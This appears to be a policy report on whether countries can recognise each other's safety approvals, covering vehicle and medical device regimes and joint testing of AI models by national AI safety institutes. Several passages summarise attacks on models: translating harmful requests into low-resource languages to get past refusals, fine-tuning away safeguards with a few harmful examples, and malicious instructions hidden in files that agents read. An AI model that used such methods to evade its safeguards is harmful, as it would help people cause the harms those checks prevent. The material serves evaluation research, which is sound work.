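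A much broader regulation, for cars that need no driver at all, is still legally a draft. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January.

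If that happens, it will be a direct example of states recognising safety approvals for AI-driven products. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A manufacturer will have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. S&P Global reported that the evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Authorities will also audit how the manufacturer manages safety. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record data.

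A safety case requires more judgement from approval authorities than a brake test does. Two authorities could read the same simulations and disagree about whether a system matches a competent driver. Recognition will then require one country to accept the other's judgement as well as its measurements. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not the "definitive validation of this technology".

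The United States and China, which have the largest robotaxi businesses, will be outside this recognition. Alongside the regulation, the forum approved a Global Technical Regulation with similar content under a different UN agreement, which both countries have joined. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) quoted the official in charge of the work as saying that both had endorsed it, along with Canada, the EU, Japan and Britain. That agreement asks members to consider putting the text into their own law, but does not require them to accept anyone else's approvals.

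National versions may also diverge. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China will add more detailed mandatory standards of its own. Officials also have to revise older rules that assume a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that by June 2026 they had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 existing regulations.

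### Medical devices after the failed annex

Medical device regulators found it easier to share audits than approvals. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began as a trial in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. An approved auditing organisation audits a manufacturer's quality management once, against the requirements of every participating country where the manufacturer sells. Each regulator then draws its own conclusions from the report.

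The participants use the same audit report in different ways. Canada has required the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still sends its own staff when it suspects a problem. The programme became simpler in February 2026, when the US began applying new rules based largely on ISO 13485, the standard the other participants already used. The EU, which has its own system of notified bodies, has taken part only as an observer.

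A shared audit saves a company several visits, but it doesn't show whether a particular device works. To judge that, countries mostly use reliance, meaning that their regulators draw on a foreign regulator's assessment. Singapore and Brazil do this, and Australia also accepts evidence from several foreign regulators. Because reliance is unilateral, these schemes avoid the problem that made the 1998 annex fail. They don't help a company from a country with a weaker regulator unless it first gets approval elsewhere.

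Medical software that uses AI goes through the same channels. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI in them, and a small regulator can use those decisions to shorten its own review. Relying on another country's decision is harder when the software changes after approval. American law lets the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future updates together with the device. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for such plans in 2023, but these do not require one country to accept a plan that another has approved. A country that relied on the original American decision still has to decide whether it has also accepted the updates.

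### What the trade figures show

Economists have tested whether mutual recognition increases trade, mostly with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. The economists then look for a difference between actual and predicted trade that an agreement might explain.

In a 2007 World Bank study of telecommunications equipment and medical devices, Silja Baller looked separately at whether companies started exporting and how much existing exporters sold. According to a summary by Correia de Brito and colleagues, she found that agreements encouraged new exporters, and that they strongly increased existing exporters' sales of medical devices but had little or no effect on their sales of telecommunications equipment. The medical device result is a little surprising, since the EU–US annex for that sector never worked. A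 study that counts signed agreements may not show whether regulators were carrying them out.

Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo built a database of agreements by industry for a 2008 article in the *Canadian Journal of Economics* and found that harmonisation and mutual recognition both raised trade between participating countries. But some mutual recognition agreements had restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefits to goods made in the member countries. Those agreements tended to reduce exports from countries outside them, mainly developing ones. An exporter there could pay a European laboratory for the same test and still not benefit. Correia de Brito and colleagues found few agreements with such rules in their survey, so governments can avoid this harm quite easily.

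Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) estimated that trade rose by about 7 per cent when a regional trade agreement dealt with technical barriers. That figure covers every kind of commitment on such barriers, not just mutual recognition. Common product rules increased trade more than recognition did, but for testing and certification, recognising each other's checks worked better than making the procedures identical.

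Poorer countries may also lose from harmonisation. José-Daniel Reyes (2012) used data on American electronics exporters and found that the EU's move to international standards brought in new competitors and took sales from established ones. Exporters in developed countries made a net gain, while those in developing countries made a net loss. Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot (2012) studied trade agreements between richer and poorer countries and found that harmonised testing procedures reduced poorer countries' trade with one another as much as a 38 per cent tariff would.

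An ordinary MRA probably saves little, because it leaves in place the larger cost, which comes from differences between the rules. One set of estimates put the cost of regulatory barriers at 19 to 23 per cent of the value of telecommunications equipment traded between the EU and the United States, even though the annex for that sector was working. The cost was only 6.5 per cent for electrical and electronic goods, where the safety annex had failed. Correia de Brito and colleagues consider the evidence of economic gains fairly weak, because hardly anyone has measured the cost of duplicate testing before and after an agreement.

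All these studies measure trade. They cannot tell a safety regulator whether recognition let more dangerous products through.

### Conditions behind the successes

Mutual recognition works only if regulators want it and have the legal power to grant it. Trade officials negotiated the 1998 agreement with strong support from presidents and chief executives, but the FDA and OSHA had to carry it out. The European Commission later concluded that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency is responsible for them. The FDA let the medicines annex lie idle, then made it work once it had a clear legal mandate and a shortage of inspectors.

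Both sides also need a test that gives the same result in any laboratory. Common rules made this possible for marine equipment and cars. Identical rules were not necessary for telecommunications equipment, because laboratories could measure a signal against either side's limit. IT security had a common standard from the start, but members reduced recognition when the standard left laboratories too much freedom. A precise test method may therefore matter more than a shared law.

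Trust grew fastest when officials could watch each other work. FDA staff assessed European inspectorates one at a time, and Common Criteria members observe a new certifier before they accept its certificates. Assessing agencies individually lets strong ones join without waiting for weak ones, and partial recognition gives a less experienced agency something to build on. However, these checks are slow and expensive. Japan decided that mutual recognition agreements cost too much to maintain and chose to approve individual foreign laboratories itself, but it had recognised only seven when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote.

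The schemes that lasted required governments to give up only a little control. The FDA can still inspect any European factory, intelligence agencies can reject a foreign certificate, and a country can keep an approved car off its roads if it proves dangerous. Recognition also lasted longer where both sides still needed it, which was not the case with the boats annex. Governments have conceded least on the riskiest products. After 28 years, the EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve the medicines.

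## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Mutual recognition worked for telecommunications equipment because a laboratory in any country could measure a radio signal and get the same result. AI safety institutes cannot yet test frontier models this consistently. Since 2024 they have run joint tests to learn why their results differ, and they now agree on many of the basics of good testing, but no institute is known to have promised to accept another's findings.

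### The International Network

In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, which called for cooperation on the science of AI safety. The statement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members, and Kenya, which had not signed, did, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

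CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the network's members confirmed a new name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety", and the network now focuses on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. This narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay, given its objections to global governance. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), its parent agency, said it would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions.

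The network holds meetings, runs joint tests and writes guidance. Britain is its coordinator for 2026. In a joint test, one institute usually leads each strand, while the others translate questions, run some of the tests or help analyse the results.

### Why comparable tests come first

Suppose British testers report that a model completed 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and Japanese testers report 50 per cent for its successor. The new model may be more dangerous, or the Japanese testers may have chosen easier tasks, given the model better tools or let it try more often. A third country, such as Canada, could not base a decision on the two figures without knowing which explanation was right.

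CSIS compared shared definitions to a common measuring stick. Governments could set different limits depending on how much risk they would accept, but they would all use the same scale.

The Common Criteria countries promised mutual recognition first and later had to cut it back. The AI institutes are taking a safer approach by comparing their methods before anyone depends on the results.

### Three joint exercises

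| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Test material | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | 3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The aim was to try out the process |
| Safety in different languages, early 2025 | 9 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | Acceptable answers averaged 85.1% and 73.7% |
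| Agents: fraud and data leaks, published July 2025 | 9 across both agent strands | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | Safe behaviour averaged about 46% and 23% |
| Agents: hacking, published July 2025 | 3 ran tests and 3 more helped with analysis | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, with 10 attempts at each | About 68% and 57% on the easier benchmark, 11% and 8% on the harder one |

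In a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on school-level mathematics, questions about a supplied text, and general knowledge in 14 languages. Their experts met weekly and documented their choices. NIST acknowledged that models probably already scored too well on two of the benchmarks for them to reveal much, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together. One lesson was that minor differences in method could change the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

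The second exercise covered ten languages and tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in others, such as Kiswahili or Korean. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran every test. A third AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

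Both models were usually a little less safe outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. These figures are averages, and some individual gaps were larger. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on one type of harm.

The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as kept.

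Four Korean reviewers also disagreed significantly about some answers, and the same reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Translation changed the meaning of other questions. In Malay, for example, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it.

Differences between national laws created a harder problem. One prompt tested whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. Two institutes could therefore agree on what a model had written and both be right to grade it differently.

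Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computer set-ups, which was the closest the exercises came to a comparison between laboratories. In Japan's run, 63.7 per cent of the attempts to trick one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English. The model therefore resisted about 36 per cent of the Japanese attacks, whereas the lowest share resisted in Singapore's run, for the same kind of attack in Japanese, was about 50 per cent. The different set-ups may not explain this gap, because Japan also seems to have used automated grading, while human judgement decided Singapore's scores. Anyone wanting to recognise either result would first need to know which difference caused the gap.

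The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were requests to commit a crime, and others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent would read.

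The better agent behaved safely on 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 14 to 35 per cent. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. These rates were higher than in the earlier exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Several of the institutes' fixes made the human grading more trustworthy. For example, the institutes hid the AI's verdict from annotators, who had seen it beside each answer in the second exercise.

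Some good safety scores were misleading. One agent scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canada's team concluded that the agent was probably worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. A government that recognised the Farsi score as evidence of good safeguards would be relying on the agent's poor Farsi, which the developer was trying to improve.

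The sample was also small. If an agent behaves safely on 46 per cent of 156 tasks drawn at random, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

The true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 54 per cent. If two institutes each drew their own 156 tasks, their results could differ by as much as 11 points through chance alone. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

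### What changed the hacking scores

The British-led hacking strand examined the causes of variation most closely. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same security puzzles and starting conditions, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in Intercode but 11 per cent of those in Cybench, which uses professional-level puzzles. A certificate stating that a model "failed most hacking tests" would therefore mean very little unless it named the tests.

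On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Raising the limit on the text a model could process per task from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) made almost no difference.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. For the stronger model, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the average Intercode score by about 39 per cent. The full results describe this decline in model E, but the list of key findings attributes it to model F, so a foreign institute that read only the key findings would adjust the wrong model.

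Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made them look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than they were. An institute that accepts another country's score needs the record of each attempt to spot such errors.

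### Who controlled the tests

Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommended common testing infrastructure because it makes joint work more efficient. Common infrastructure also removes some accidental differences between institutes. But when Singapore runs nearly all the tests on its own platform, the other institutes are mostly checking Singapore's work, and a fault in the platform can affect every language at once.

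*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises Kenya's limited role in the second exercise. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and the records show no right to do so. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, writing ten fraud tasks with their tools and helping to analyse the hacking results. Even so, grading answers does not give an institute the experience it would need to check a foreign evaluation from start to finish.

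The gap is wider for Lesotho because none of the exercises covered Sesotho, which most people there speak. The results for Kiswahili and Telugu suggest that neither a model's safeguards nor an AI judge can be trusted to work equally well in another language. Lesotho could reuse the method, but it would need local speakers to translate the prompts and grade the answers.

The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. The United States took part only in the pilot, although the hacking strand used software its centre had written. All the models the network has named are open ones from 2024, which institutes could run without asking a company for access. They were a sensible choice for learning how to test, but they are far behind the models of December 2026.

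### From exercises to written guidance

In 2026 the network turned from joint tests to guidance. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement. It says, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the result is, check the records for errors, and consider different languages and cultures. Each of these points addresses a problem that the joint tests had exposed.

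By July the members had completed their first guidance on best practice, for outside evaluators as well as government institutes. According to AISI, it explains how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep suitable records. The members next plan to work on more guidance, particularly on agents.

The institutes have not settled how much to reveal. Canada's institute published a paper that favours maximum transparency, with exceptions for material such as biological test questions and ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers. The exceptions are reasonable, but they mean a partner would have to take some of the most serious findings on trust or see the evidence in private.

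### Partnerships between pairs of institutes

Two governments working in private can share more than a larger group working publicly. In April 2024, the United States and Britain agreed that their institutes would work closely together. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that the institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic. This test came closer to an official safety assessment than the network's exercises did because it examined a leading company's new model, though no licence depended on the result.

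The newest arrangement is between Britain and Canada, which renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two governments may share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

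They also promise to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This is the closest the announcement comes to mutual recognition, and it covers security practices, not test results. Neither side promises to accept the other's findings or to skip a test the other has already done.

The partnership could still save work. If British testers privately warned Canada that a model could break into a company's network, Canadian officials could examine that ability first. Canada's institute is much smaller, so it would probably gain more from sharing information. Staff exchanges would help both sides, because the people who run a test know about faults and compromises that may not appear in the final report. American medicine inspectors similarly learned to trust their European counterparts by watching them work.

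### The Paris plan for reporting results

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 would make more of this evidence public. In the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories commit to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to creating a shared repository that anyone can consult. The repository could hold testing tools, instructions for simulated attacks, risk assessments and results. The signatories also recognise that the International Network can help make methods and results more comparable.

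A good reporting format would prevent many of the misunderstandings in the joint exercises. It could require each report to state the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts, the margin of error, any faults in the test environment, and who graded the answers and in which language. A small regulator could then see whether two reports were comparable before interpreting them.

Neither the format nor the repository seems to have appeared in the four weeks since the declaration. That is too little time to call the plan a failure, but the declaration doesn't specify a host, budget or deadline. The network has also found the first step difficult. At San Diego, participants thought that report templates could be useful but could not agree on how flexible they should be. A more flexible template can suit new kinds of test, but it makes results harder to compare because readers have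 to work out the differences themselves.

Another difficulty is that only four of the network's ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, are among the signatories on the Dutch list. The others could still use the format voluntarily. The exception for sensitive findings could also leave out much of what governments most need to know about hacking or biological weapons.

### What became of the 2024 proposals

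Shortly before the network's first meeting, *Safer together* proposed that institutes specialise, for example with one focusing on incident response and another on technical testing. Each could then build on the others' work and compete less for scarce staff. The essay also called for mutual recognition of evaluations.

The institutes have specialised informally. Singapore has led the work on languages and Britain the work on hacking. In 2026, Singapore, Canada and France each wrote about a different open question in evaluation. The essay also suggested a secretariat, which could rotate among members, stay in one country or sit inside an organisation such as the UN. Britain's role as coordinator for 2026 looks most like the rotating version. Mutual recognition has made no visible progress.

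The essay's warning about relying too much on partners now looks sound, since the American request to developers in 2026 showed how quickly one institute could lose access to new models. If Canada had left all its hacking tests to Britain, it might have lost that information too. It would be safer to have at least two institutes test each important subject, which costs more but also provides a second opinion.

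A separate proposal, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), addressed who should write the standards. It compared three groups of countries by how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much expertise they had.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
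| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terms and methods that need wide participation |

The paper presented these routes as complementary, with the institutes keeping them consistent with each other. The first group could agree on a standard quickly and later submit it to the international committee, which usually revises its standards only every five years.

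The International Network most resembles the first group, with Kenya in place of Germany and Italy. It has produced guidance on how to test but not the safety thresholds the paper suggested. Thresholds are harder because governments must agree on how much danger is acceptable, and most institutes have no mandate to decide that. The limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents fits the task proposed for the second group, but it is not a testing standard. The ISO/IEC committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 remains active.

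### Sharing methods, results and decisions

The institutes have partly agreed on a shared method for running tests. Their network has common guidance, and its members have used the same prompts, software and grading instructions in joint exercises. But the guidance leaves many choices open, and no member has to follow it.

Institutes share a result when one gives another its findings on a particular model. The US–British test of Anthropic's model is an example, and the partnership between Britain and Canada allows for more sharing of this kind. The published scores from the network's second and third exercises identify models only by labels such as "Model A" or "Model E", so a regulator could learn from the exercises how to test a model but not whether to allow a particular one.

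A shared decision would also settle what happens after the test. Britain and Canada might agree, for instance, that if either institute found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, both countries would keep it off the market until the developer fixed the problem. No institutes are known to have such an arrangement. It would require a common threshold and the legal power to act on it, and the British and Canadian institutes cannot even compel a developer to hand over a model for testing.

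## Why states rarely accept each other's AI safety assessments

When a government accepts a foreign assessment instead of doing its own, it gives up a chance to catch a mistake. Six obstacles make that harder to justify for AI than for a radio transmitter. Better testing could reduce some of them, but the others come from national law and competition between states, and would remain even if every laboratory got the same result.

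### Results depend on how testers run the test

A model's score depends partly on how testers present the questions, which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. John Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 fixed 12.5 per cent of a set of real software faults when it could browse, edit and test the code, compared with 1.3 per cent when it had only retrieved extracts. The same year, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that another model solved 15.9 per cent of similar problems when given one attempt at each, and 56 per cent when given 250.

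Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but tools and effort still matter in testing because a determined attacker would use both. A laboratory that allows one attempt may therefore pass a model that would fail at a laboratory that allows more.

Results also depend on which tasks the testers choose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports how OpenAI's model did on three sets of hacking tests. On the first set, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It averaged 59 per cent on the second set and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on the third. A government could use one of these figures to support almost any view of the model. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide, since the model did better on hard challenges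 than on medium ones.

One remedy is for everyone to use the same testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's free tool. Sharing a tool makes it easier for a partner to repeat a test, but two institutes using Inspect can still choose different tasks or set different limits on effort.

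Agreed reference tests would help with the choice of tasks, but they go out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian software company noze, relays OpenAI's figures for a benchmark on exploiting security flaws. The model scored 100 per cent on the original version and 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, a country that accepted the first score would have learned only that the model got the maximum score on that test.

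A fixed test makes results comparable but gradually becomes less informative. Replacing it with a new test solves that problem but makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Institutes could make the results comparable by running an older model on each new set of tasks, much as exam boards reuse some questions to compare one year's candidates with the next. Irregular did something similar by giving GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same tests. The newer model did better on all three sets of tests, so two governments could agree that it was more capable even if they preferred different tests.

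Governments would find it harder to agree on how dangerous a model is than on how it ranks against others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the simulated networks in its hacking tests lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. Shared tests could let governments accept each other's rankings of models fairly soon, but a common pass mark would require much better evidence about what happens outside the laboratory.

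### Models change after the assessment

A certificate describes a product at one point in time, but AI developers keep updating their models and customers adapt them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a model maintained by another company. That company may update the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot keep using the version that was assessed. A hospital could buy a certified assistant in January and be using a different model by March without having changed anything itself.

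The British institute has tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The first version completed it in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the second completed it in six of ten, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had managed.

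Ten attempts are too few to prove that the model's success rate doubled. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The industrial attack is better evidence of a real improvement. A foreign certificate that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

Customers can change a model substantially after it has been assessed. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. A regulator that had accepted a foreign assessment of the original model would have known very little about the safety of the adapted version.

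Lee and colleagues propose keeping a safety case and updating it with each round of design and testing. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that the new rules on driverless cars require. Developers would use one tool to build the case, a government body or accredited assessor would use another to check it, and a registry would store approved versions for other agencies to consult. A mutual recognition agreement could then cover a specific version and a list of changes that would not need new approval.

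This would work well for an open model, because anyone can calculate a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file and check that it matches the version in the registry. With a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a foreign regulator mostly has to trust the developer to report changes. Contracts could require notice of every update, but someone would still have to decide which old evidence was still valid. The cheapest approach is probably to run a small set of automated tests on every version and repeat the full assessment when those results change or the developer retrains the model.

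### Safety in another language or another hospital

The UN's scientific panel concluded in its November 2026 brief that developers do most of their safety work in widely spoken languages, especially English, so a model's safeguards may be weaker in other languages. According to UNIN's summary, the panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and found that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text.

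Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University measured the second problem in 2023. They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. The model helped with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English but 53 per cent of those in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in several languages that have little training data could get help with 79 per cent of the requests.

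GPT-4 is now an old model, and more recent tests have found a smaller gap between English and other languages. In the institutes' joint exercise in 2025, safeguards were usually only a little weaker outside English. But that exercise covered ten languages, most of them with tens of millions of speakers. Yong's team also showed that weak safeguards in one language endanger everyone, because an attacker in London can use a free translation service to make harmful requests in Zulu. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for testing in African languages.

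Performance also varies by language. IrokoBench, a set of tests that David Adelani and colleagues published in its current form in 2025, covers 17 African languages, including Sesotho. The best open model they tried, Gemma 2 27B, performed only 63 per cent as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and open models have improved since. A country that chooses an open model to save money should still check that it works in local languages, regardless of the results of a foreign evaluation in English.

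Results may not even carry over between hospitals in one country. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues examined a widely used American program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the program missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

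The panel proposes that countries create test sets with native speakers. A regulator could use these to supplement a foreign assessment, and neighbouring countries could share the cost. More people speak Sesotho at home in South Africa than live in Lesotho, so the two countries could develop one set of questions together. They would need two written versions because they spell the language differently.

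Local tests work best for software with a single purpose. A few thousand X-rays from local patients can show fairly well how TB-detection software will perform in Maseru. No test set could cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do, so local testers would have to choose the most serious risks and leave the rest to foreign evaluators.

### One product under several laws

Even if two governments trusted the same measurement, their laws might require them to measure different things. Faveri and colleagues cite collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards.

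New York City, for example, bars employers from using software that ranks job applicants unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no passing score. In the EU, the same software will count as high-risk from December 2027. Its provider will be able to assess its own compliance with requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. European employment law also prohibits discrimination on grounds the New York audit does not cover, including age, disability and religion. A New York audit would therefore cover only part of what European law requires, and a European self-assessment would not meet New York's requirement that the audit be independent.

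Laws on frontier models also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would probably face the EU's stricter duties but none under California's law, so California would have no official finding about it for the EU to recognise.

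Officials in different states may also use the same word for different duties. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026), written for the United Nations University, compares the rules of Britain, China, Singapore and South Korea. It notes that terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition and vary in meaning between legal systems and cultures.

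One remedy is common documentation. Chin and colleagues describe a process in which the developer discloses how it designed and built a system and how people will use it, and each institution that wants to adopt the system compares those facts with its own principles. The developer could then prepare one file for four countries, and none of them would have to change its law. The team also recommends that organisations certify their own ethical conduct, but this would do little to reassure a regulator that already doubts the developer's claims about itself.

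Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, propose a machine-readable risk record, which they compare to the nutrition label on food. The record would be a structured file that accompanies the AI system and describes its bias, its energy use and the origin of its data. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups. Regulators could then use software to extract the figures their own laws require.

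The proposal has a precedent in the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. The US government made these lists common by asking for them when it bought software, without negotiating a treaty. A health ministry could likewise require risk records in its contracts for X-ray software.

However, a shared format does not settle which measure of fairness matters. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. A program selects 80 per cent of the qualified people and 10 per cent of the unqualified people in each group:

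Men: 80 + 10 = 90 selected, or 45 per cent

Women: 40 + 15 = 55 selected, or 27.5 per cent

The program is fair by one common measure, equalised odds, because equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being selected. But it looks unfair under disparate impact, another measure, because women's selection rate is only 61 per cent of men's, and American regulators have long treated a figure below 80 per cent as a warning sign. Wasi and colleagues mention both measures as acceptable options, so two developers could fill in the record correctly and give regulators opposite impressions of the same program.

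Requiring both measures would solve that problem, but each government would still have to decide how much inequality to allow. Wasi and colleagues accept that their record does not harmonise legal thresholds. Its three main subjects also exclude the dangers that most concern AI safety institutes, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. A list of software components is easier to verify than a fairness score, which depends on who ran the test and which data they used. Risk records could save companies much paperwork and help regulators exchange test results, but they would not make one country's rules equivalent to another's.

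### Who gets to see the model

A government can check another country's safety finding only if it can examine the model or the evidence. In 2026 the United States showed how much such access depends on the developer's home country.

The US government had been tightening its control over AI models for months before the dispute with Britain. In June, an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Mythos and Fable, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The White House also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials also began approving the lists of organisations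 with early access to the two companies' models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House called participation voluntary.

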